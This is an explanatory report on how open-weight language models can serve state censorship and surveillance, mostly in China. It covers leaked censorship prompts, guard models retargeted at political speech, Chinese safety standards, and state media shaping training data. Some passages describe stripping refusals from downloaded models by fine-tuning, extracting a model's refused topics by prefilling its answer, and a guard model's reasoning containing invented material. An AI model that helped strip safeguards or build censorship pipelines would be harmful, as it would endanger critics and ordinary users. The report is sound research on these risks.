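# Open-weight language models in state censorship and surveillance

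## What are open-weight models, and what do state censorship and surveillance systems do?

An open-weight language model is an AI model for text that anyone can download and run. The name comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it writes in reply to a given input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are closed: the company keeps the weights, and users send text to its service and get an answer back. (OpenAI has also released two open-weight models, under the name gpt-oss.)

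State censorship and surveillance consist largely of searching posts, messages and files for the few that officials care about. Language models do this quickly, so they are useful to security agencies. A model on an agency's own machines suits a secretive agency better than one on an outside company's servers.

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training code or data, so the common label "open source" is usually wrong, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts. The difference hardly matters to a government that only wants to run a model. Such a government also loses little quality by choosing an open-weight model. The report, published in February 2026, put the best ones less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks.

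### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a closed model has several ways to limit how customers use it. It trains the model to decline certain requests, a behaviour known as refusal. It writes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the model. It can also check customers' identities, keep logs, scan them for misuse and close accounts.

Most of this depends on the text passing through the developer's machines. Under local deployment, where users run the model on hardware they control, the developer has no logs to read, no account to ban and no way to take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to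 the old one. It could not have done that with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. If the developer publishes a corrected version, users don't have to install it.

Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so a downloaded copy includes them. Its owner can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples undid even techniques designed to resist such tampering. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Filters outside the model are even easier to defeat, since the user can leave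 them switched off.

The developer has to take any safety measures before it releases the weights. It can test the model, give access in stages, and leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific domains can build fairly durable safeguards, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. Filtering is therefore unlikely to produce a model that cannot censor. Telling a complaint about a mayor from a recipe takes only ordinary reading comprehension, which a developer could hardly remove without making the model useless.

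Developers can also attach legal terms to their models, but few do so in a form that would bind anyone. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21.2% referred to a usage policy in their documentation. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which leave little legal room to forbid particular uses, covered 61.4%. Alibaba has written a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' documentation pages nor their licences mention it. Chae and colleagues add that even where a policy might be binding, the developer often has no practical way to detect violations. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a Japanese model, defends a licence with no use restrictions on the similar ground that people who intend misuse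 may ignore the terms, while responsible users are burdened by them.

### From collection to action

In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase and got the same result.

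The platform had the message, software judged it, and the platform suppressed it. Cases with more serious consequences need more steps, because somebody must work out who wrote the text and decide what to do about that person. A state text-monitoring system is therefore best understood as a series of steps, and a language model is much better suited to some of them than to others.

| Link | What happens | What a language model can contribute |
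|---|---|---|
| Collection | Platforms, network operators and police gather posts, messages and records | Very little; access comes from law, ownership or interception |
| Sorting | Software separates what officials care about from everything else | Most of the work: labelling, ranking, translating, summarising |
| Linking to a person | Officers tie a post or account to a name | Some of it: extracting names, places and relationships, and comparing them with files the agency supplies |
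| Human review | A reviewer settles the unclear cases | A summary or a recommendation for the reviewer |
| Action | A platform deletes a post or closes an account; police question or detain someone | An automatic deletion, if software carries out the model's verdict; no arrests |

China built the systems that collect and link data long before it had language models. Radio Free Asia's *China's homegrown tech boosts global surveillance, social controls* (2025) traces them to the Golden Shield project of 1998, a plan for integrated digital surveillance that included the censorship system now known as the Great Firewall. By 2017, according to *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017), the project was trying to connect surveillance equipment across the country with personal information in public records. That same year, according to *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, from the newsletter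 NetAskari, a national push began to get provincial police bureaus to digitise and pool their data so that officers could query it. Downloading a model gives a government none of this, but a government that already has the data and the officers may lack only a way to read the data.

Even in China, the links between agencies' records are imperfect. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy underneath. They call AI a workaround for this fragmentation, which suggests that the files a model would need to link are still held in separate offices.

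Law writes that people still make the final judgment on ambiguous posts, but human review does little if reviewers aren't allowed to disagree with the machine. In Xinjiang, police used a data platform called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out Uyghurs for investigation. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and that superiors ordered officers to follow the platform anyway. The platform was in use before language models became widely available, and human review failed because of those orders.

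Some states exert control by shutting down the internet, which leaves them no posts to read or sort. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that Iran imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown in the history of the survey.

### The tools that came before language models

The oldest sorting tool is the keyword list. Software compares each post with a list of banned words and blocks it, deletes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Text recognition and transcription extend this method to images and audio. Keyword filtering is fast and cheap to run, but it catches innocent uses of banned words and misses banned ideas phrased in other words, which is why Chinese internet users have become so good at evading it with puns and homophones.

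Classifiers, which spread in the 2010s, are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into a few fixed categories. They typically produce a probability, and the operator decides what happens at each level. Ryan and colleagues, drawing on Baidu's own material, report that the company's Content Censoring Platform blocks items with high scores and sends those with lower scores to restricted circulation or human review. Baidu now builds the product on its own Ernie language models. It also offers a version that runs entirely on the client's servers, so a censor who wants to run software where no one else can see it can buy it from a willing vendor and doesn't strictly need a publicly downloadable model. Ryan and colleagues do not specify which Ernie model the platform uses, so it is unknown whether that model is open-weight.

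A classifier needs good training examples, but as more people censor themselves or speak in code, there are fewer examples of open dissent to train on. Law describes this effect, which scholars call the authoritarian data problem. Posts from foreign platforms help only partly, because people write differently there.

Companies therefore still employ human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 advertisements for these jobs that Chinese companies posted in 2025. The work is entry-level and most often pays 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly US$420 to $840), yet employers ask for "political acumen" and the ability to spot topics that are about to become sensitive. Many of the recruits also report the software's mistakes to its engineers, helping to train the system that may replace them. Some employers ask for Uyghur or Tibetan. Chinese commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle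 those languages poorly, and Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, likewise judge that AI is less effective at policing minority languages than outsiders tend to assume.

Companies pay for this because Chinese law holds a platform responsible for what its users post. The Cybersecurity Law has banned content that incites ethnic hatred since 2017, and Lopez and Ottinger note that rules in force since March 2020 oblige platforms to police anything that "undermines ethnic unity". The state sets the limits, and private firms do most of the monitoring at their own expense, often with tools that Tencent, Baidu or ByteDance sell them. The party running a model for censorship may therefore be a small company that has to pay for compliance, so a free model has an obvious appeal.

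Besides deleting content, China has an industry that tracks and ranks what people say online and reports it to officials, which is known there as public-opinion monitoring. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) traces the industry back about 18 years and describes its efforts to automate, from a 2016 call for "big data" to a leaked dataset of instructions for language models.

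### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a government uses AI for repression rest on very uneven support, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

A use is *confirmed* when independent or official records show it. In March 2025, the prison administration of Fujian province stated that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of criminals from their communications, family background and risk assessments. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the passage that Ryan and colleagues quote does not specify which version the administration uses or whose machines it runs on. An official statement like this is enough to confirm that the agency uses the model, but not that the resulting predictions are any good.

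A use is *reported* when the claim comes from a single source, such as a vendor or user. Eefung, a Changsha company that sells public-opinion monitoring to government and corporate clients, claims in its advertising that its system makes report-writing more than ten times as efficient. Ryan and colleagues describe the product but do not name an underlying model, open-weight or otherwise.

*In development* covers systems that someone is building or testing. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory says on its website that its ultimate goal is a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. It is unclear whether the laboratory is building on open-weight models, and a research goal is not evidence of a working police tool.

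The weakest grade, *possible*, covers applications that are technically feasible but have no record of use. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent and similar proposals for feeding camera footage, social media posts and social-service reports into AI models that would warn police of trouble before it happens. A patent is not evidence that anyone has built or tested a system, so without other evidence this application stays in the *possible* grade. The China Media Project also does not tie the proposals to any open-weight model.

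### Why the evidence is skewed

Very little of this evidence comes from people who set out to give a balanced picture. Leaks can be vivid, but what they reveal is accidental. Geedge Networks is a Chinese company that sells censorship and surveillance systems abroad. Its leaked minutes and progress reports show its researchers exploring how language models could process huge volumes of intercepted data, including people's location histories, according to Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026). The documents are good evidence of intent and of work in progress, but they don't establish that any client received such a tool. They also don't show what Geedge's competitors are doing.

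Procurement notices are a more systematic source. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes how the research group C4ADS searched for terms common within the security system and found more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, which it used for a report on Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such a search misses purchases that officials describe in other words or make in secret. Local governments do most of the buying, and ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* warns that official secrecy makes even total spending hard to reconstruct. Tenders also show what an agency wants, which it may not get. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, for example, studies what the Chinese military has asked for. An agency that downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen for free has no purchase to announce, so the notices will tend to show servers,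 installation work and vendors' packages but not the model itself.

Vendors err in the other direction, since a company selling surveillance has every reason to exaggerate what its product can do.

These sources also overrepresent China, which publishes tenders and is studied by many researchers. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) calls the Chinese system "one of the most documented" in the world. A lack of evidence about another country may reflect restraint there or only less research.

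The remaining source is AI companies' reports on customers they have caught. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises one from September 2026, in which Anthropic described disrupting a suspected Chinese intelligence operation on Claude. Anthropic could report the operation because the operators' requests passed through its own service. If the operators had run Kimi or Qwen on their own server, no AI company would have seen the requests or been able to report them.

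## How does a language model decide which posts to censor?

A language model sorts posts by processing each one together with a written policy. The policy names the categories the censor cares about and describes them in ordinary words. It usually ends by specifying the form of the answer, such as a category, a priority from one to three, and a sentence of explanation. The model writes an answer in that form, and simple software acts on it. For example, the software might delete priority-one posts, hide priority-two posts from search results, and send priority-three posts to a reviewer. These rules need no AI, and the operator can change them without changing the model.

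A resident of a Chinese county might post, "Congratulations to the county on the third opening ceremony for the new bridge. We are all looking forward to the bridge." A keyword filter would let this through because every word in it is harmless. The censor could add "bridge" or "opening ceremony" to the list of blocked words, but the filter would then delete traffic reports and the county's own announcements. A classifier might catch the joke if its training examples included enough similar jokes.

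A language model has a better chance of catching the joke, since it has learned from a lot of text how people use mock congratulations. If the policy covers "content that ridicules local officials or alleges waste of public money", the model might answer "local government, priority two, implies that officials keep celebrating a bridge that does not exist", even though nobody wrote a rule about bridges. But the model can't tell from the post whether the county is in the middle of a scandal about bridge money. A reviewer who lives there would know this, and it may determine how much the officials mind the joke.

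Some systems use a score instead of a priority. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) trained a Meta model to begin each answer with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as the score. The operator sets score limits for deletion and review, as with a classifier. With lower limits, the system catches more forbidden posts but also deletes more innocent ones.

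### The leaked dataset

The best public example of such a policy comes from a dataset that Marc Hofer of NetAskari found on an unsecured server in China. TechCrunch described the dataset in March 2025. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), it takes up 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 pieces of content and prompts.

China Media Project analysed a small part of it and found the same instruction attached to each article. The instruction addresses the model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and tells it to put the article into one of 38 categories. The model returns its answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read directly. When the researchers pasted the prompt and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, it returned one of the listed categories in that format, so an ordinary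 consumer chatbot could do the job without special training.

The 38 categories run from culture and sports to politics. The prompt marks three as "highest priority": military information, social developments and current affairs. Social developments include social problems, grievances about people's livelihoods, and emergencies. Topics in the sample's articles included a doctor's imprisonment for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police were holding without charge. Under current affairs, the prompt lists "Taiwan's political situation", the only explicit example in any category.

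The dataset is more mixed than second-hand accounts suggest. Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, relays TechCrunch's findings and refers to 133,000 "flagged examples" on subjects such as political satire, corruption, labour disputes and Taiwan. But China Media Project's sample also includes state media announcements and a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their Himalayan border, which no Chinese censor would want to remove. The 133,000 figure is better read as a count of items to sort than as a count of censored posts. Some of the articles have since disappeared from the internet, but there is no evidence that this sorting caused it.

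The sorting was also slightly inconsistent, with articles about officials sentenced for corruption appearing under both social developments and current affairs. This would matter to someone compiling statistics, but much less to a censor, because both categories are top priority.

The evidence of a link to the state is suggestive but indirect. The instruction's stated purpose is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services". That phrase alone does not identify a government buyer, because the industry also serves companies. In 2013 the newspaper Southern Weekly reported that local governments made up 57 percent of the industry's clients. The instruction's priorities are stronger evidence, since few companies would need to put troop movements above all other topics.

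It is also unclear who made the dataset. China Media Project links the server to Baidu and sometimes writes as though Baidu built the system, but says it could not confirm that Baidu was the source. It does not know whether regulators required the categories or a company devised them. *Leaked AI Dataset Reveals China's Censorship Ambitions* (Parvez, 2025) attributes the work only to "Chinese entities". The model the prompts were written for is unknown, and so is whether it was open-weight. The files contain articles from roughly February to December 2024 and show that someone was preparing a language model to sort news for public-opinion monitoring. They do not show an agency using the results, so the evidence supports a grade of *in development*.

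The word "annotator" in the prompt suggests another possible use. Labelling data is a standard step in training a model, and China Media Project cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that machines now do about 60 percent of that work in China. Whoever built the dataset may have wanted a large model to label the articles once, so that a smaller, cheaper classifier could learn from the labels and screen each day's posts. The large model would then never process live posts, and an investigator who examined the finished system might find only the small classifier.

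### Guard models

AI companies build guard models mainly to check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. These models sort text by whether it breaks a stated content policy. Several are open-weight, so a censor who wants a ready-made sorter can download one.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern. Inan and colleagues took a small Llama 2 model and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, using a single machine with eight A100 chips. Their categories were violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning, none of them political. But the model received the categories as text with each item, and in some training examples the researchers deleted a category and changed the label to match, so that a violent message became "safe" if the violence category was missing. This trained the model to apply whatever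 list it was given. Anyone who wants different categories can write them into the prompt, add a few examples, or fine-tune the model. When fine-tuned on a public dataset called ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the data to match a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

OpenAI extended the idea in October 2025 with two open-weight models called gpt-oss-safeguard, which reason in writing about the policy before they give a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) says that customers always decide which policy to use, and suggests that a gaming forum might look for posts about cheating, or a review site for fake reviews. The licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy the models freely, though OpenAI also publishes a usage policy for them. In its help pages, OpenAI says that it doesn't serve these models through ChatGPT or its paid interface, so it can't see the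 policies that people write for them.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard applies a fixed policy that includes political content. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" among its categories and defines them as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. As written, this is an ordinary rule against disinformation, but its effect depends on who decides what is false, which the definition does not specify.

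Qwen3Guard also has a middle verdict, "controversial", for text on which policies could reasonably differ. To find such text, its developers trained pairs of models on the same material but with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model strict and the other lenient. They labelled an item "controversial" when the two models gave different verdicts. The operator can choose a strict mode, which treats these items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. A censor could switch to strict mode before a party congress and back to loose mode afterwards without retraining the model.

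The developers' own tests give some idea of accuracy, although they used different measures. Llama Guard was measured by AUPRC, which summarises how well a model balances flagging only content that breaks the policy with missing as little of that content as possible, across every possible score cutoff. F1 combines the same two aims at a single cutoff. A perfect result is 1 for AUPRC and 100 for F1.

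| Model | Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta's own test prompts | AUPRC | 0.945 |
| Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation test, with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | AUPRC | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard | The same test, with descriptions and two to four examples per category | AUPRC | 0.872 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI's moderation test | F1 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Several policies at once, all labels correct | Accuracy | 46.3% |
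| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Chinese political prompts | F1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Chinese political responses | F1 | 90.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | The same Chinese political prompts | F1 | 19.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | The same Chinese political responses | F1 | 28.0 |

The 46.3 percent accuracy in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) understates how well the model applies individual policies, because an item counted as correct only if the model got every one of several policies right. With ten policies, for example, a model that was right 93 percent of the time on each would score about 48 percent if its errors were independent. In an outside comparison, *PAM* (2025) reports an average score of 0.81 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b across seven tests of single policies.

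Qwen3Guard's political scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the test prompts were harmful. Alibaba's test contained 1,412 prompts, 862 of which it had labeled harmful, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 76. The model's score of 88.6 in strict mode is clearly better than that, but its 72.3 in loose mode is lower. Forbidden posts make up a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, so these scores are a poor guide to how many innocent posts the model would flag on a real platform.

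Llama Guard 3's very low score probably reflects a difference in policy more than in ability, since Meta did not train it to use Alibaba's definition of a politically sensitive topic. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), scored 84.3 on the same prompts, so a small model can do the task if it is trained for it.

The same software works for both ordinary moderation and political censorship because only the policy differs. A rule against posts that deny a massacre can have the same length, format and three possible verdicts as a rule against posts that mention the massacre.

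There is no documented case of a government using Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or Qwen3Guard to censor political speech, though it is possible. Withdrawing these guard models would not hinder a censor much, because a general-purpose model could apply a simple policy almost as well. On OpenAI's moderation test, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.4, and the version with guard training scored 82.9. Guard training helped more with complicated rules. When the test involved several policies at once, the scores were 32.5 percent without it and 46.3 percent with it.

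Guard models may be most useful to censors who lack examples of dissent. In simulations that Law cites, posts from abroad did not make up for this shortage. A model that takes its policy as text needs far fewer examples. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when developers don't have enough samples, but says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

A censor could also use language models to generate training examples. The Qwen Team's training set had 1.19 million items, many of them synthetic. The team gave language models keywords and had them write prompts that broke each rule. For unsafe answers it used base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse. Several Qwen models then labelled the material by vote, and their labels closely matched those in a small human-checked set. The same method could produce artificial dissent in bulk, though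 nobody has documented a state doing so. Artificial dissent would resemble criticism already in the generating model's training data, so it would be less useful for detecting new jokes.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a more complete package, consisting of an open guard model with adjustable policies and a platform that customers can install on their own infrastructure. It comes with 97,000 Chinese training samples translated from existing safety datasets. A model trained on them would learn what insults and dangerous requests look like in Chinese, but would learn little about how Chinese people disguise political speech.

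### What Chinese companies sell

Many Chinese platforms can buy a finished system instead of building one from these parts. Ryan and colleagues describe the main products, largely from the sellers' own material. Their account is good evidence that the products exist and of what they are for, but how well they work is only *reported*. The study does not identify an open-weight model behind any of them.

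Tencent, which owns WeChat, sells a platform called Tianyu that checks text, images, audio and video, and uses it on its own services. Another Tencent product, the Intelligent Content Security Audit system, monitors users as well as posts. It gives accounts a risk score based on their behaviour, increases the penalties for repeated violations, and keeps detailed logs. One feature can check nicknames, personal signatures, internal announcements and group chat messages in office software for prohibited content, so an employee can face sanctions for a remark made only to colleagues.

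Baidu divides the work between two products. The Content Censoring Platform screens material before it reaches feeds or search results, and a central dashboard shows when a sensitive topic suddenly becomes popular. The Human–Machine Review Platform handles what remains. It separates high-risk items from ordinary ones, presents them to reviewers, records each decision with the rule behind it, and returns the decisions to the engineers as training data. Clients can run both products on their own servers. This helps them comply with Chinese rules on keeping data in the country, which makes the products easy for state-linked customers to buy. Baidu also reports working with the police on more than 100 criminal cases. These involved fraud and cybercrime, not speech, but the same process for passing flagged posts to the police would work for speech cases.

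ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, uses software to screen videos before recommending them widely. The software can leave a risky video online but show it to almost nobody, which is harder to detect than deletion because the author can still see the post. Since March 2022, regulations have also required recommendation systems to "adhere to mainstream values", so the ranking software promotes approved material as well as limiting the reach of the rest. A language model's labels would be as useful for promotion as for suppression, which could explain why the leaked dataset includes a bulletin about friendly soldiers.

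Smaller companies sell to customers who care more about warnings than about deleting posts. Eefung, the Changsha company that advertises faster report-writing, also has a product called Eagle Strike, which monitors social networks around the clock and alerts clients to trouble early. Eefung founded a data-processing research centre with the National University of Defense Technology, a leading military university. This connection makes it plausible that the armed forces use Eefung's products, but does not prove it.

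### What still needs people

Chinese companies kept hiring human censors even with these products on sale. In the 100 job advertisements from 2025 that Ryan and colleagues reviewed, employers wanted people who could handle satire, coded speech and the Communist Party's changing red lines. Some asked for familiarity with anime, games or online novels, since a joke about a character may be about a politician. The researchers also cite the Open Technology Fund, which counted more than 3,000 human resources companies recruiting or supplying censorship staff in 2025.

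Managers of review teams could earn 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a month (about US$1,400 to $2,800), more than three times as much as most reviewers. According to the advertisements, they should know databases, analyse how the software performs and report problems to engineers. Much of their work is therefore managing both the reviewers and the software.

Job advertisements are only indirect evidence of what software can do. A company may keep human reviewers because the software misses things, because it faces legal penalties for mistakes and a reviewer costs only 3,000 yuan a month, or because it is slow to change. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for reviewers. A better test is to give language models the kinds of text they supposedly get wrong.

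Early results supported the employers. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), models were good at sorting censored posts into set categories but poor at explaining references that needed regional knowledge. In the Indian data, for example, terms related to "MSG" looked like spam. Human evaluators found the models' explanations only moderately helpful. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a paper on Chinese insults disguised by sound, reviews earlier work and concludes that language models easily catch explicit violations but misread homophones and emoji, and that people are still needed to interpret implied meaning. However, much of that earlier work dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since.

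More recent research suggests that puns are still comparatively hard. *CIBuzzBench*, published in September 2026, tests models on Chinese internet slang, such as "4000+", a coded curse that people use to get past filters. When models had to explain what an expression meant, they did worst on homophone puns and on expressions that depend on rhetorical or figurative language. Giving the instructions in Chinese instead of English reduced overly literal readings, but models then more often confused expressions that have similar purposes but different shades of meaning.

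A censor could tolerate many of these errors. The models had to explain the slang in English, which is harder than noticing that a post is hostile or odd, so a system that cannot explain a pun may still send it to a reviewer. Mistaking a harmless pun for a political one does a platform little harm compared with the penalty for missing a political one. The benchmark does support the narrower claim that models still handle wordplay worse than other slang.

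*Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) collects nine methods of disguise from the Chinese internet that would make a more demanding test, but it does not yet test models on them. None of this research directly measures how well a current model catches political satire, so it neither confirms nor refutes the employers' view on that point.

Red lines also shift. A topic can become forbidden overnight when a leader loses favour, and a model whose training ended months earlier cannot tell this from the text of a post. If a guard model takes its policy as text, however, an employee can add a sentence to the policy and the model will apply it to the next post. OpenAI gives this as a main advantage of the approach, because it can change the rules for its own products faster than it could retrain a classifier. People still have to notice or anticipate the change and write it down, but a few well-informed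 employees could do that for an entire platform. The thousands who now apply the rules post by post would have less to do.

Large models are also slow and expensive to run, so even OpenAI does not run its reasoning model over everything. In some domains, such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out potentially relevant text, and the larger model examines only that. A censor who copied this arrangement would keep keyword lists and classifiers for the first pass and use the language model for the work reviewers do now. Reviewers would get the posts the model classified with low confidence, along with its explanations. They would have to treat those explanations with care, since OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy it was applying.

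Law is more hopeful about the limits of this technology and writes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". Law's example is the protest against China's strict COVID-19 measures in which people held up blank sheets of paper. The argument is strong for classifiers, which depend on past examples, but weaker for a language model, which can apply a general rule to wording it has never seen, as with the county's missing bridge. A blank sheet is harder for the model because there is nothing on it to interpret. But the protesters' advantage lasts only until an official understands the gesture and adds a line to the policy covering every post that describes it.

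Law also advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly and avoid the wordplay common at home, so that the state cannot collect coded speech to train its software. The advice makes sense for protecting the codes, but it exposes the people who follow it, because plain criticism is the easiest kind for a language model to find.

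## How does state censorship get into the downloadable models themselves?

Chinese developers also censor what their own models write in three ways. They choose the training texts, fine-tune the model to avoid some answers and prefer others, and add a filter to their public chatbot or paid interface to block any unwanted answers the model still gives. The filter stays on the company's servers, so a downloaded copy carries only the effects of the training data and the fine-tuning.

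### What the Chinese rules require

The detailed rules are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, undermining national unity and harming the national image. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and bad answers in fields such as medicine. Alibaba's cloud division, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

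A company must sample each source of training data, such as a website or an existing dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company cannot use that source. After collection, it must sample the data again and then filter everything it keeps. Because the 5 percent limit applies to whole sources, a company might have to exclude everything from a newspaper that often covers Chinese protests, including its football reports and recipes.

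An appendix suggests how to check the results:

| What inspectors check | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
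| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question about China would fail, because the questions it should answer include some about the country's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer has to train it to answer them acceptably, which in practice means staying close to the official line. The developer can't rely on a filter for this, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing, and the 90 percent mark applies to that output.

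The standard does not directly bind published weights. It applies to "service providers", who offer generative AI to the public through a chat window or a programming interface. The Interim Measures, China's 2023 regulation on such services, exempt research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news report by a volunteer community, found no provision in the Measures about publishing weights. A developer could therefore publish a less censored model than the one it offers as a service in China. Tests of downloaded models suggest that developers mostly don't, presumably because it is simpler to train one model for both purposes.

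The standard is formally voluntary even for public services, since the two agencies class it as "recommended", but it is meant to support the registration of AI services. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

### What the training data contain

Developers outside China don't have to follow this standard, but their models also learn from text that the Chinese state wrote or selected. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. They looked for documents that shared long passages with government-scripted newspaper articles or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or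 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the rest, so a developer who excluded official Chinese media would still take in most of this material.

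To find out how such text affects a model, the researchers trained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B further on Chinese documents. They chose it partly because its original training included little Chinese. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted news answered that it was not and cited "people's democracy". This is good evidence that state media can change a model's political answers, but the size of the effect may differ in a larger model trained on far more Chinese.

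The researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they looked for indirect signs. Several GPT and Claude models correctly completed 3 to almost 10 percent of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. GPT-3.5 also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their own borders, models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries where the state controls the media more tightly. That last result is only a correlation. The team has since repeated the comparisons with newer models. According to its project site, *Model Audit*, a panel of six language models judged which answers were more positive.

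Ordinary censorship can shape a model even when no government is trying to influence AI. When a platform deletes a critical post, it also removes that post from the text that future models might learn from, while the state's own articles remain freely available. According to PBS, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect them to try.

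### What fine-tuning suppresses

Fine-tuning has a more direct effect because the developer can train the model on the exact questions it is supposed to handle differently. Researchers can study this by writing the beginning of the model's answer and having the model continue it. Can Rager and David Bau did this with a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, which then listed topics it had learned to refuse (China Media Project, 2026). It produced a completely different list in Chinese.

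China Media Project tried the same technique on Qwen. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports some of the guidelines that Qwen produced for questions about China, such as "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world". The guideline for other countries was to be "neutral and objective". These guidelines are best read as a clue to what Alibaba rewarded in training, not as a leaked company document, because a model can invent a plausible rule to explain its own behaviour.

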